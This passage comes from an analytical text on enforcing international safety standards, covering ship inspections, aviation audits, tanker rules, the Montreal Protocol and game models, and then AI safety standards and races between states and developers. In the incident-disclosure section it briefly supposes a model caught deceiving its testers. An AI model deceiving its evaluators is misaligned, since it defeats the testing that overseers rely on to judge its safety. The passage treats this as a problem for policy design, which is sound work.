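| All flags | 16,474 | 688 | 4.2% | |

Thirty-five inspections are too few to say much about Cameroon on their own, but between 2023 and 2025 inspectors detained ships from Cameroon, Tanzania and Comoros in 162 of 597 inspections, or 27 percent. Part of the gap between these flags and others probably reflects the kinds of ship that use them. Inspectors detained general cargo ships in 6.8 percent of inspections and container ships in 2.0 percent, so a registry full of old general cargo ships would have a relatively high detention rate even if it supervised them as well as Norway does. But owners of such ships also choose their flags, so comparing only ships of the same type and age would hide some of the effect of registry competition.

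Panama and Liberia are on the white list, although their detention rates are above the average, because the method compares each flag with a detention rate of 7 percent (Paris MoU, *Explanatory note*, 2026). It tests whether a flag's record over three years differs from that rate by more than chance would explain, at a 95 percent level of certainty. If N is the number of inspections, a flag goes on the black list when its detentions exceed 0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645√(0.07 × 0.93 × N), and on the white list when they fall below 0.07N − 0.5 − 1.645√(0.07 × 0.93 × N).

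Panama had 338 detentions in 5,731 inspections, and the white-list limit for that many inspections is 369. If the yardstick were 4 percent, close to the actual average over the three years, the black list would start at 255 detentions for Panama, which would be far over the limit. Liberia would be on the grey list, about three detentions short of the black list. The lists identify the very worst flags well, but a flag doesn't have to perform especially well to be on the white list.

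IMO does not publish a comparable ranking. Its audits of member states became mandatory in 2016, and it had audited 94 percent of its members by the end of the first cycle. *IMO concludes first mandatory audit cycle covering 168 Member States*, a notice from the marine surveyors' institute IIMS, reports that the audits revealed recurring weaknesses and their causes. According to The Maritime Executive's *IMO ramps up campaign to close flag state enforcement gap*, the weaknesses include gaps in some countries' laws and enforcement. IMO can advise a member's officials but cannot penalise the member for these weaknesses.

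IMO publishes its audit results mostly in combined form. IMO's *Analysis of consolidated audit summary reports (CASR)* describes a study of 68 audits from 2016 to 2019 that found five main areas of recurring problems and four main groups of causes. This helps IMO plan its training, but shipowners and ports cannot use it to find out which governments supervise badly. In a December 2025 resolution, IMO (2025) reaffirmed that flag states have primary responsibility for controlling their ships. The next audit cycle begins in July 2027, and Shipping Australia (2026) reports that IMO will then use risk to decide which states to audit first and will keep in contact with states between audits.

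### What an aviation audit score measures

ICAO scores each state on whether it has a proper system for supervising aviation. Its auditors work through a standard list of questions, 790 of them in the edition used from 2022 to 2024, and the state's effective implementation score is the percentage of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* gives an average score of 68.67 percent across 159 states at the end of 2024. Ten years earlier the average was 62.47 percent.

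The questions cover eight elements of supervision, from passing an aviation law to resolving the safety problems that inspectors find. States score best on the early elements, averaging 78.3 percent for their main aviation laws, 63.1 percent for continuing surveillance of airlines and others, and 57.1 percent for resolving safety problems. Since 2014, scores for the first five elements, which cover laws, organisation, staff qualifications and guidance, have risen by an average of 9.6 points. Scores for the last three, which cover licensing, inspection and correction, have risen by less than 4 points.

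States in western and central Africa averaged 82.6 percent for aviation laws, close to the 84.5 percent average in Europe and the North Atlantic. For resolving safety problems, the African states averaged 35.7 percent, while those in Europe and the North Atlantic averaged 70.5 percent. A government can pass a model aviation law in a year with outside help, but it needs paid inspectors with political backing to make an airline ground an unsafe aircraft.

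Accident investigation scored lowest of the eight technical areas, at 56.05 percent, while airworthiness scored 82.5. One possible reason is that checking aircraft protects the country's own passengers and airlines, while much of the benefit of an accident report goes to airlines elsewhere. ICAO attributes the low score to many states' lack of the necessary laws, money and investigators, and to the fact that auditors began to cover accident investigation only in 2005, six years after airworthiness. The late start cannot be the whole explanation, because air navigation and airports joined the audits at the same time and each now scores about 66 percent.

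The score rates the regulator, not the airlines, so a country with excellent airlines can still score badly. All questions count equally, so an outdated procedure lowers the score as much as a shortage of inspectors, but ICAO also calculates a separate score for the questions that most affect safety.

Scores can also be out of date. ICAO compared states' results between successive audits over ten years and found that the score rose in 50 cases, by an average of about 21 points, and fell in 39, by an average of about 15. ICAO takes this as a sign that audits help. But scores fell in more than four cases out of ten, which suggests that supervision weakens easily when a government's attention moves elsewhere, and that a good score from eight years ago may mean little. In ICAO's newsletter about the audits, *Insight* (2026), the official in charge of the programme sees a clear need to explore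 time limits for old results. The same issue describes training that helps auditors tell a process that exists on paper from one that people actually use.

In 2025 ICAO carried out 20 audits and related activities, which produced 2,862 findings of weakness. States or ICAO postponed another seven. ICAO closed 985 findings during the year.

ICAO also attributes part of the long decline in fatal accidents to the audits, along with better technology and other measures. It compares the actual number of accidents with the number there would have been if the accident rate had stayed at its lowest level from 1975 to 1999. Aircraft were becoming safer for other reasons during that time, so the difference between the two numbers does not measure the audits' contribution.

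### How ports and airspace make neglect costly

Neither IMO nor ICAO can fine a negligent state, but other states can refuse entry to its ships and aircraft, or make their visits slow and expensive. This is access-based enforcement, which denies ports, airspace or markets to those who do not meet a standard.

Under SOLAS, a port inspector checks a ship's certificates and must accept valid ones unless there are clear grounds to believe that the ship's condition does not match them. If there are, the inspector must keep the ship in port until it can sail safely, or let it go to a repair yard. The inspector must also inform the flag state's consul and the organisation that issued the certificates. A ship that is unduly delayed is entitled to compensation, so governments have a reason to use this power carefully.

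Ports then use a flag's record to decide which ships to inspect. Under the Paris MoU, a ship can count as low-risk only if its flag is on the white list and has submitted evidence of an IMO audit. Low-risk ships can go two or three years between regular inspections, while high-risk ships face one about every six months. A ship that earns $15,000 a day loses $75,000 in a five-day detention, plus the cost of repairs. An owner with a choice of flags will therefore pay something to avoid one that attracts inspectors.

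Ships that are detained repeatedly can lose port access. The Paris MoU's members banned 19 ships from their ports in 2025, up from 15 in 2024 and 11 in 2023. Of the 45 bans over the three years, 33 followed multiple detentions. Most of the others involved ships that were allowed to sail to a repair yard but never arrived.

Governments have a stronger position in aviation because a foreign airline needs permission to operate scheduled flights to their airports. The American regulator, the FAA, assesses whether other governments supervise their airlines to ICAO's standards. When a government fails, its airlines may keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones, and American airlines cannot sell seats on those airlines' flights under a shared flight number. Because the penalty applies to every airline in the country, well-run airlines have a reason to press their government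 for better supervision.

The FAA withdrew Mexico's top rating in May 2021. Mexican airlines could not expand in the United States, their most important foreign market, while American competitors could. Mexico amended its aviation law before the FAA restored the rating in September 2023. The European Union has published a list of banned airlines since 2006. Some bans cover a single airline, and others cover every airline that a particular government supervises. The EU banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007 and removed the last of them from the list in 2018.

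### Enforcement among ten states

In the ten-state example, a state that skips the precaution saves 6 and loses only 1 itself, so it ends up 5 better off. Suppose each state that enforces the rule can make a violator lose 1 by delaying its ships or turning away its airlines. If five states enforce the rule, the violator gains nothing by skipping the precaution, and if six do, it does better to comply.

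If only the states that take the precaution enforce it, each state's best choice depends on how many others comply. When k other states comply, a state that skips the precaution still receives k from theirs, but they take k away from it, leaving it with 0. If it complies, it receives k + 1 and gives up 6, for a total of k − 5. It therefore skips when three others comply, because complying would give it −2, but complies when eight do, because it then gets 3. Once six states comply, each of the remaining four gains by joining them.

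The precaution now has a tipping threshold, like the shared data format. No state wants to go first, but a large enough group can draw in the rest and keep its members. Members no longer have to deter violations by threatening to abandon the precaution, which would hurt them as well as the violator.

Enforcement costs ports money, because they have to pay inspectors and a strict port may lose cargo to a laxer one nearby. This could bring back free riding, since each port would prefer its neighbours to detain the ships. But an inspector who stops a leaking tanker protects the local harbour as well as everyone else's, and neighbouring ports can agree to apply the same rules so that ships gain little by moving between them. The Paris MoU's members also share inspection results in one database, so a port can benefit from inspections in other countries.

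States also differ in how large a loss they can impose on a violator. If one large market could impose a loss of 6, it could enforce the standard alone. The United States comes close to this with Mexico's airlines, but it has much less influence over an airline that flies only within Asia.

### What enforcement has changed

The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre tested this idea in *Flagging Standards* (2006), a book on safety, labour and environmental rules at sea. She found that open registries raised their standards when ships under poorly regarded flags risked exclusion from ports or markets. With registries competing, standards settled somewhere between the lowest possible level and that of the strictest states. The positions of Liberia and the Marshall Islands on the Paris lists fit her account, since both sell their flags to owners who need regular access to European ports.

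The worst-performing flags have changed less. Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Annual Report 2018 Published* lists Comoros, Tanzania and Togo as the flags with the most bans from 2016 to 2018, and all three were still on the black list in 2025. The black list as a whole shrank from 14 flags to 10. Registries with many customers in the enforcing ports seem to have improved or stayed respectable, while a few others earn their income from ships that the better registries would not want.

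Studies of individual ships also find some effect. Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff studied inspections by the Swedish authorities from 1996 to 2001 and found that deficiencies fell by about 63 percent at a ship's next inspection. Some of that fall may have happened anyway, because a ship inspected on an unusually bad day will tend to look better the next time. Sabine Knapp and Philip Hans Franses used accident records and found that inspections modestly lower the chance of a very serious accident. The effect is hard to measure because inspectors choose the ships they think most dangerous, so a simple comparison of inspected and uninspected ships could make inspections look harmful.

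The port authorities sometimes claim more than this. *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*, about a similar agreement in Asia and the Pacific, states that the falling accident rate and its strong correlation with the detention rate prove that inspections work. The members carried out 35,546 inspections in 2025, so an effect is plausible. But better ships would have fewer accidents and fewer detentions whatever had improved them, so the correlation alone cannot show that inspections caused the improvement.

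### Ships that avoid inspection

Enforcement by ports depends on ships needing those ports. Suppose, in the ten-state example, that a violator can replace half of its lost trade by dealing with less demanding customers. It then loses only 0.5 for each state that enforces the rule. Even if all nine other states enforce it, the violator loses 4.5, less than the 5 it saves by not complying, so it never gains by complying.

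After Western governments imposed sanctions in 2022, much of the trade in Russian oil moved to a "shadow fleet" of mostly old tankers, which carry it to buyers, especially in Asia, who do not apply the sanctions. By late 2025 the European Union had barred more than 500 ships from its ports, but a tanker sailing from the Baltic to India has no need to stop in Europe, so the ban has little effect on it. The Paris MoU warns that such ships may be substandard and can pass along its members' coasts without calling at a port, so they fall outside its regular inspections.

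The shadow fleet therefore hardly shows up in the detention statistics. Gabon's registry grew quickly by taking in tankers that carried Russian oil, but Paris MoU inspectors checked only two of its ships in 2025, and a flag needs 30 inspections in three years to appear on any of the MoU's performance lists. Oil tankers had a detention rate of 2.7 percent that year, below the average for all ships, but that rate covers only tankers that still came to port.

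Detentions are more frequent in the Black Sea. IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025* gives a rate of 9.07 percent of ships inspected, and the Paris rate calculated the same way would be about 4.7 percent. Some substandard ships may have moved to the Black Sea to escape stricter ports, but the region has long had many old vessels, and inspectors in the two regions may apply different standards.

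Coastal states have limited power over ships that only pass by. Under the law of the sea, a state that suspects a tanker of breaking pollution rules in its exclusive economic zone, which can extend 200 nautical miles from the coast, may ask the ship for information. To board it, the state generally needs evidence of a substantial discharge, and to detain it, evidence of a discharge that causes or threatens major damage. A badly rusted hull does not justify either step, even if it is obvious that the hull may fail.

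Some ships go further and claim a flag without the flag state's knowledge. Shipping Telegraph's *Ship detention rate for 2024 rises on European port state control body* quotes the Paris MoU's warning about the growing number of these "false flag" ships, which carry no genuine certificates of registration. In its report for 2025, the Paris MoU again singled out false flags and fraudulent certificates as problems that need worldwide cooperation. Sanctions help explain the growth. When governments press registries to remove sanctioned tankers, the owners move to smaller registries, and some eventually run out of real ones.

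The methods that work on Panama or Liberia fail when a ship flies a false flag, because no registry fears losing customers and inspectors have no flag state they can usefully notify. A false flag also creates a risk for the owner, since warships may board a vessel on the high seas if they reasonably suspect that it has no nationality, and no government is likely to protest on its behalf.

Estonia stopped the tanker Kiwala in April 2025, found that it had no valid flag, and held it until the owner had corrected a long list of faults. By September the tanker had been renamed Boracay, and its claimed flag was Benin's. French forces boarded it that month off France's Atlantic coast, but it sailed on a few days later.

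## Rewriting a costly rule so that following it pays

Port inspectors can check a tanker's tanks and pumps, but they cannot see what its captain emptied into the sea a week earlier. In the 1970s governments used this difference to curb the dumping of oil from tankers, which they had been trying to stop since the 1950s.

### Two rules for the same tankers

An empty tanker needs extra weight, or ballast, to sail home safely. Crews used to fill some of the cargo tanks with seawater, wash out the others, and pump the oily mixture overboard before reaching port. In the teaching case *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, Mitchell (1995) estimates that the oil clinging to the tanks was about 0.4 percent of the cargo, or 400 tons on an average tanker. Tankers discharged a million tons or more a year this way, about twice as much as entered the sea through accidents.

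MARPOL, the main international convention on pollution from ships, limits these discharges in three ways. Within 50 miles of a coast, a captain may discharge only water that leaves no visible trace of oil. Farther out, the limit is 60 litres of oil per mile. Over the whole return voyage, a tanker may discharge no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity. The voyage limit is by far the strictest. At 60 litres a mile, a captain could discharge all 400 tons in less than 8,000 miles, but the voyage limit allows that ship under 7 tons.

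The convention also requires equipment. Segregated ballast tanks hold only seawater, so the ballast never touches oil. Crude oil washing cleans the cargo tanks with oil instead of water, so the crew can keep most of the residue with the cargo. Large tankers built before 1980 need one of the two, those built from 1980 to 1982 need segregated tanks, and later ones need both. Such rules begin at 20,000 tonnes deadweight, a measure of how much a ship can carry, according to the National Academies' *Oil in the Sea III* (2003).

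The two sets of rules applied to the same countries over the same years, and both gave the industry strong economic reasons to cheat, so Mitchell (1994), in *Regime design matters*, could compare them while holding much else constant. He found "dramatically higher" compliance with the equipment rule. By the early 1990s, well over 90% of large tankers had the equipment required for their age.

There is no comparable rate for discharges, because most happened unobserved. *Marine Pollution*, a report to the US Congress, counts almost 2,400 confirmed cases between 1993 and 1998 in which foreign commercial ships illegally discharged oil, garbage or other harmful substances into American coastal waters. That figure covers every kind of commercial ship and excludes undetected discharges.

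The costs make the result more surprising. Segregated tanks added $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to each voyage. If a tanker makes 200 voyages in its lifetime, that comes to $26,500 a voyage before interest. Careful operation within the discharge limits could save $17,000 a voyage in oil. But the shipowner often did not own the oil, so an independent owner did the extra work and much of the saved oil went to somebody else. Mitchell notes that oil companies liked the voyage limit because it forced independent shipowners to conserve cargo.

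### What the equipment changed

A tanker captain could break the discharge limits at night without anyone's help. Patrol aircraft and naval ships had to find him, and outside the coastal zone, only the courts of his ship's flag state could prosecute. The limit on discharge per voyage was easier to check. A tanker that arrived to load with clean tanks had almost certainly dumped its residue, so inspectors in oil-exporting countries could presume a violation. But those countries had little reason to delay the ships that carried their exports.

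If a captain saves $10,000 by dumping and has a one in a hundred chance of being caught and fined, the fine has to exceed $1 million to deter him.

An owner who wanted a tanker without segregated tanks needed a shipyard to leave them out of the design, a classification society to certify the ship, and an insurer to cover it. None of the three had much to gain by helping, and each could lose business or face a claim if a port later refused the ship. Classification societies already surveyed hulls for many flag states, so governments could add the new requirement to existing surveys.

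The tanks would also still be missing years later, so any port inspector could discover the violation and the port could detain the ship. Mitchell attributes the equipment rule's success to this combination of visibility, credible penalties, low costs for governments and prevention. *Heterogeneities at Two Levels*, his article from the same year, describes the rules as preventing most violations and deterring the rest.

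### Visibility or a change of game

The economist Scott Barrett explains the tanker rule's success differently. Barrett (1998) argues that international cooperation is limited by the difficulty of deterring free riders, who can stay outside a treaty, rather than the difficulty of making members comply. On this view, the rule worked because it gave governments and owners more to gain by joining. As more ports refused tankers without the equipment, those tankers lost value. Coastal states also had their own reason to refuse these ships, since the oil might wash up on their beaches.

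Mitchell's comparison cannot settle which explanation is right, because the equipment rule was both easier to check and easier to make a condition of entering port. Other evidence could distinguish them. If Barrett is right, owners should have equipped their ships slowly until enough important ports required the equipment, and then quickly. Tankers trading only between ports that did not require it should not have installed it. If Mitchell is right, compliance should have been high as soon as shipyards and classification societies applied the rule, even among tankers that never visited a port that required the equipment. On his explanation, better detection should also improve compliance with discharge limits, even though one captain's compliance gives others no reason to comply.

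Both accounts could be right about the tankers, because Mitchell mainly explains why owners installed what the treaty required, while Barrett explains why governments would accept and enforce such a treaty.

Power also mattered. *Intentional Oil Pollution* (Mitchell 1993) describes how the United States replaced Britain as the country pressing hardest for controls. The United States cared more about the problem, had more influence, and could see that the earlier policies had failed. Shipping states considered segregated tanks an unnecessary expense, and Mitchell says they accepted them largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more. American power cannot by itself explain the difference in compliance, since the same governments also adopted the discharge limits, but it may explain why an equipment rule existed.

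### Barrett's model of a trade ban

*Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), a set of lecture slides from Ruhr-Universität Bochum, outlines the general argument from a 2016 paper by Barrett. The argument starts with the same Prisoner's Dilemma as the costly precaution among ten states, where each state that takes the precaution gives up 6 and provides 1 to every state, including itself.

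A treaty can get some states to take the precaution even without penalties. In Barrett's version, states first decide whether to join. The members then decide together whether to act, and outsiders decide for themselves. As when the ten states dealt with each other repeatedly, seven can take the precaution while three free ride, because a group of six would only break even. Together the ten gain 28 out of a possible 40.

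Now suppose that members stop trading with non-members, and that a state loses g for each country it can no longer trade with. A state that stays out loses trade with every member, while one that joins loses trade with every non-member. If c is the cost of the precaution, joining is at least as good as staying out once the number of other members reaches a tipping threshold of 4.5 + (c − 1)/(2g). The table rounds this threshold up to whole states and shows how it depends on c and g.

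| Trade loss per country (g) | Others needed if the precaution costs 6 | Others needed if it costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | The tenth state still gains by staying out | 7 |
| 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 |

The ban does nothing if trade is worth too little. If trade is worth enough, the last few states prefer to join, and in the end no state has to restrict trade. But more than half of the other states must join first, because a state that joined alone would lose trade with everyone else. Port enforcement needed fewer states in the earlier example, where the enforcing states lost nothing by turning away bad ships.

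The ban on trade with countries outside the agreement also addresses what economists call leakage. When some countries restrict a product, factories may move to countries that have not, and the pollution moves with them. A government that expects this has less reason to restrict the product, because doing so will cut less pollution. The ban removes the export market that would have paid for the new factories.

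### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol applied this method to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. It banned trade in CFCs between members and non-members, and later extended the ban to some products containing them. The treaty could take effect only after at least eleven countries, representing two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. A government that ratified early therefore did not risk joining a tiny group cut off from most of the market.

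*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) treats the minimum as a way to get states past the tipping point. It cites Wagner (2015), which found that early adoption by some countries caused others to adopt because of the trade restriction. This is better evidence of the restriction's effect than the treaty's near-universal membership, since states might also have joined because the treaty cost little to follow.

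Phasing out CFCs turned out to be fairly cheap. Aerosol makers could use other propellants, and electronics firms found they could clean circuit boards with water-based solutions or redesign the process so that the boards needed no cleaning. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Around the time of the Montreal Protocol, American officials estimated that cuts would benefit the United States far more than they cost, even if other countries did little. By that estimate, the United States was not in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the treaty did not need to change its incentives.

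Many poorer countries wanted more refrigerators and had done little to damage the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol gave them ten more years to make the cuts, and in 1990 its members created a fund to pay the extra cost of switching to substitute chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had pressed for such help. A government received the money only if it joined the treaty, much as African countries could get meningitis vaccine by reporting an epidemic.

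Trade restrictions, substitutes and the fund all encouraged governments to join, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. In the table, a cheaper precaution lowers the threshold, and so does a larger loss of trade. Substitutes and the fund reduced what a government gave up by joining, and the trade ban increased what it gave up by staying out. A treaty without a cheap alternative to what it restricts would need much stronger trade penalties, which governments might be unwilling to impose.

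In *The Paris Agreement*, a set of slides on climate policy, Barrett concludes from cases like this one that the international system is very bad at enforcement and very good at coordination. He recommends treaties on particular technologies, such as standards for ships, aluminium plants and electric cars. CFCs are also greenhouse gases, and he cites an estimate that the Montreal Protocol cut emissions by four to five times the amount that the Kyoto Protocol aimed for and missed. This shows how much a successful treaty can achieve, but Kyoto dealt with a harder problem, because the fuel that a whole economy runs on is much harder to replace than the coolant in a refrigerator.

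### Linking trade to cooperation in the laboratory

Barrett and Dannenberg studied a simplified version of the Montreal Protocol with volunteers, because governments cannot rerun the real one without its trade ban. They were responding to the economist William Nordhaus, who had proposed a climate club, a group of countries with a common carbon tax that would put a tariff on imports from nonmembers. Nordhaus assumed that nonmembers would have agreed beforehand not to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that countries would keep such a promise, because fear of retaliation is what restrains tariffs.

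In their theory, the outcome depends heavily on whether outsiders can retaliate. If they cannot, linking trade to a costly contribution can produce several results, including one in which every country joins regardless of what the others do. If they can, only two results are possible. Either free riding remains the better choice, or there is a tipping point and states can end up all inside or all outside.

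All states are better off if all of them join, but staying out is safer for a state that is unsure what the others will do. As the table above shows, joining benefits a state only when more than half of the others have joined, so a state that expects about half of them to join does better by staying out.

In the experiment, a player who contributed gave up 5, and every player, including the contributor, received 2. Groups voted on whether to make trade cooperation conditional on contributing. Under the unilateral rule, a single vote in favour imposed the link on everyone. Under the multilateral rule, the link required a majority, whose size depended on the tipping point, the number of players who had to join before the rest gained by following. The experiment also varied the gains from trade relative to the shared benefit, and larger gains lowered the tipping point.

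Groups tried linking less often under the multilateral rule than under the unilateral rule, but they succeeded more often when they did. Players also earned more overall under the multilateral rule, especially when trade was worth relatively little. Groups did better when the value of trade was high, although in theory it should not have affected what players did.

This supports the design of the Montreal Protocol, which did not require any government to start a trade war alone. But the players did not have to answer to voters or exporters, and for a government the hardest step may be agreeing to link the two issues.

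A minimum number of members works because negotiators can write it into the treaty. Natural thresholds are less clear. If countries know the emissions level that would trigger a disaster, each has a strong reason to do its share, because falling short ruins everyone. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* reports that when the same two researchers made the level uncertain, the problem turned back into a Prisoner's Dilemma. Players were unlikely to cooperate because each contribution only slightly reduced the chance of disaster, and they could leave it to others.

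Better forecasts would help only if they were quite precise. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* suggests that the uncertainty may have to shrink to between 10 and 30 percent of the threshold's value. In its experiment, groups received an early warning but still did not contribute enough to be certain of safety.

### When everyone wants the same thing and still fails

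Turning a costly rule into a coordination problem helps only if states then coordinate. *The Corona-Pandemic* (Caparrós and Finus, 2020) examines weakest-link games, in which the smallest contribution determines everyone's benefit, as when a quarantine fails at its weakest border. In the standard experiment, each player picks a number from 1 to 7 and receives 60 plus 20 times the smallest number picked, minus 10 times their own number. Each player gets 130, the best possible result, if everyone picks 7, but only 70 if everyone picks 1.

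When everyone picks 7, no player can gain by picking a different number. Yet when groups play repeatedly, the average choice falls below 2 and the smallest falls close to 1.

A player who picks 7 gets only 10 if anyone else picks 1, while a player who picks 1 always gets 70. As with the quarantine, a player needs great confidence in everyone else before taking the risk. In a group of eight where the others independently pick either 7 or 1, each of them must be about 91 percent likely to pick 7 before it is worth doing the same. One careless player can therefore make picking 1 sensible for everyone, and after a round in which someone picks a low number, the others have even less reason to pick a high one. Caparrós and Finus show that quite small mistakes are enough to cause this decline.

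Groups do better when they can exclude members who contribute too little, and in one experiment groups with that power reached the best result. Refusing entry to ships or goods is a form of exclusion, which may help explain why refusal works even where states mostly want the same thing. Financial rewards, lower costs and advice from earlier players also helped groups do better.

Countries also differ in how much protection they want. If a poor country prefers a level of 3 and a rich one prefers 6, the rich country gains nothing by going above 3, because the poor country's level determines the result for both. The best level for the two together is between 3 and 6, and the poor country will go that high only if the rich one pays it to. The Montreal Protocol's fund made such payments to phase out CFCs. Without payments, a uniform standard tends to settle at the level the least willing member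 prefers.

### What an easier rule may leave out

An equipment rule can be easy to enforce and still fall short of the result governments want. Mitchell writes that the discharge limits would have eliminated essentially all oil pollution from tankers, at lower cost than the equipment, if ships had complied with them. Governments accepted the more expensive equipment rule because they could check whether ships followed it.

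The loss of safety was small for segregated ballast tanks because the ship's design keeps the ballast clean, so even a careless captain has no oily ballast to dump. Other equipment works only if somebody runs and maintains it.

The ballast water rules show how much this matters. Ships take on water in one port and release it in another, along with larvae, algae and bacteria that can establish themselves there. IMO's Ballast Water Management Convention limits the number of living organisms in the released water. Most ships comply by installing an approved type of treatment system, which may filter the water and then kill the organisms with ultraviolet light or chemicals.

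In a 2026 article in the shipping press, Wei Chen and nine co-authors argue that regulators enforce the certificates for these systems instead of the quality of the water. During a trial period without penalties for ships, half of the sampling events found more organisms in the water than the rules allow. Only 1 percent of 170,000 inspections found deficiencies.

The two figures measure different things, since most inspectors check documents and equipment but do not analyse the water. The sampling was also voluntary, so the samples may not represent the whole fleet. But a failure rate anywhere near half would mean a ship can satisfy its inspector and still release water the convention forbids.

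Poor maintenance explains only some of the failures. Chen and his colleagues cite an IMO document that reports poor results even where crews had installed, maintained and operated approved systems correctly. When systems were tested on first being installed on ships, they passed after removing only about 94 percent of organisms, far below the target in the approval tests. Most failures involve the larger organisms, which are harder to kill, and some recent systems have no filter to keep them out.

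The United States tried making ships test their own discharges and report the results. The reports were so inconsistent that regulators could not use them to enforce the limits. Chen and his colleagues compare this with early sewage regulation, when authorities approved a treatment plant once and licensed its discharges without checking them again. Rivers stayed dirty, they say, until regulators began regular sampling in the 1970s. They recommend that independent laboratories sample each ship at least once a year.

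Several of the ten work for consultancies, testing firms or equipment companies that could gain from such a rule. But their sampling figures come from the IMO trial, and they also criticise the treatment industry.

Annual sampling would bring back some of the difficulty that governments avoided with tanker equipment, because somebody would again have to catch a bad discharge as it happens. A yearly test would expose a system that never works but could easily miss one that the crew switches off between tests to save fuel.

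## What an AI safety standard would cost and return to a state that adopts it

An AI safety standard could cover paperwork, equipment or behaviour, as the rules for ships do. It could be as modest as having companies report test results on a common form, or as demanding as stopping them from training more powerful models. Companies would pay most of the direct cost, but their government would also lose something through slower growth, lower tax revenue or a weaker military. The government's gain would depend largely on whether a badly made model would do its damage at home or abroad.

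### Five kinds of rule

The table sorts five possible rules by who pays and who gains. It rests on reasoning about incentives rather than on measured costs.

| Rule | What the adopting state gives up | Who gains | Earlier rule it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared test methods and report formats | The cost of changing once | Every state that uses them | Standard phrases in aviation |
| Testing before release | Time, testers and some products | Users at home and people abroad | English tests for controllers |
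| Securing model weights | Money and some speed in research | The developer, then anyone a thief might harm | Checks on a country's own aircraft |
| Disclosing incidents | Reputation and perhaps customers | Mostly other developers and states | Outbreak reports |
| Limits or pauses on training | Revenue and perhaps military power | Everyone exposed to a disaster | The costly precaution among ten states |

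Suppose three governments want to know whether a model helps people attack computer networks, and each requires its own test. The developer runs three tests, and nobody can compare the results. With a shared method, the developer runs one test and all three governments can use the result. Like other coordination standards, a shared method should need little enforcement once enough states use it, though they may disagree about whose method to choose.

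Testing before release costs more, because the developer has to wait for the results and may have to withhold the product. The return to the state depends on whom the fault would harm. A medical model sold only at home hurts the state's own patients if it recommends the wrong doses, while a model that helps criminals write malicious software can do damage anywhere. A government looking after its own citizens would test thoroughly for dosing errors and less thoroughly for help with malicious software.

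A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. States have good reasons to protect weights, since the thief may be a rival government, but they may protect them too little. Suppose basic security costs 6 and protects a lead worth 8 to the state. Stronger security costs 3 more and is worth an extra 1 to the state and 5 to other countries, whose banks and hospitals someone might attack with a stolen model. The state would pay for basic security but not for the stronger version, even though the extra benefit to all countries is 6 and the extra cost is only 3.

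Incident disclosure has much the same incentives as outbreak reporting. A developer that catches its model deceiving testers has learned something other developers could use, but telling them may bring lawsuits or bans. An incident may also be easier to hide than an outbreak, because sick people go to doctors, while a failure during an internal test may leave traces only in the company's own records. When exposure is that unlikely, a developer needs a larger reward for reporting.

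A state sacrifices the most when it adopts limits on training, because holding back its own companies also protects states that do nothing. But the limit may have no effect on those companies if negotiators set it above anything they plan to build.

Once its result can block a release, a common test is partly a coordination standard and partly a costly safety standard. States still gain by using the same method, but a government whose largest company is about to lose a launch has a reason to apply that method carelessly. It could give the testers two days instead of two weeks. Other states would then trust its results less, and the shared method would lose some of its value. Governments could avoid this by agreeing only on the method and letting each decide what to do with the result, but then the agreement would not cover the costly decision of whether to block a release.

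*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, similarly treats races for capability as a Prisoner's Dilemma, the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt (another name for the assurance game), and standard-setting as coordination. The stag hunt label seems the least secure, because whether a state wants to be careful when others are depends on how dangerous it thinks carelessness would be.

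### A race between two states

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on that judgement. Two states each choose between developing AI carefully and racing. If both are careful, each gets a payoff of 4. If one races and nothing goes wrong, it gets 6 and the careful state gets 0. If both race and nothing goes wrong, each gets 2, because they compete away much of the gain. If either or both race, there is a probability p that racing causes a disaster, which leaves each state with −4.

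On average, a state gets 6 − 10p if it races alone, −4p if it is careful while the other races, and 2 − 6p if both race. The last column of the table shows how confident a state must be that the other will be careful before it does better by being careful too.

| Chance of disaster (p) | Both careful | Racing alone | Careful while the other races | Both race | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
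| 0.1 | 4 | 5 | −0.4 | 1.4 | Racing is always better |
| 0.2 | 4 | 4 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 4 | 3 | −1.2 | 0.2 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 25% |

When p is below 0.2, a state does better by racing whatever the other state does, so the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and when p is above 0.2 the race is an assurance game.

The confidence figure comes from comparing the expected payoffs of care and racing. Let q be the chance that the other state is careful. At p = 0.3, care is at least as good as racing when 4q − 1.2(1 − q) ≥ 3q + 0.2(1 − q), which requires q to be at least 0.58. For other values of p, q must be at least (1 − p)/(4p). For any p below 1, a state that expects the other to race does better by racing too, because it faces the same risk of disaster either way and racing gives it a chance at the gain.

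### Models in which developers cut safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a level of precautions from 0 to 1. Its score is its skill minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of precautions is its chance of avoiding disaster. A team that takes fewer precautions is therefore more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does.

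The result depends on how many teams compete and how hostile they are. Enmity, the model's measure of hostility, is 0 if a team does not mind who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Suppose skills range from 0 to 2 and no team knows any team's skill, including its own. Two teams with an enmity of 1 take full precautions. With five such teams, each takes 40 percent of full precautions, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. Halving the enmity among the five reduces that chance to 20 percent.

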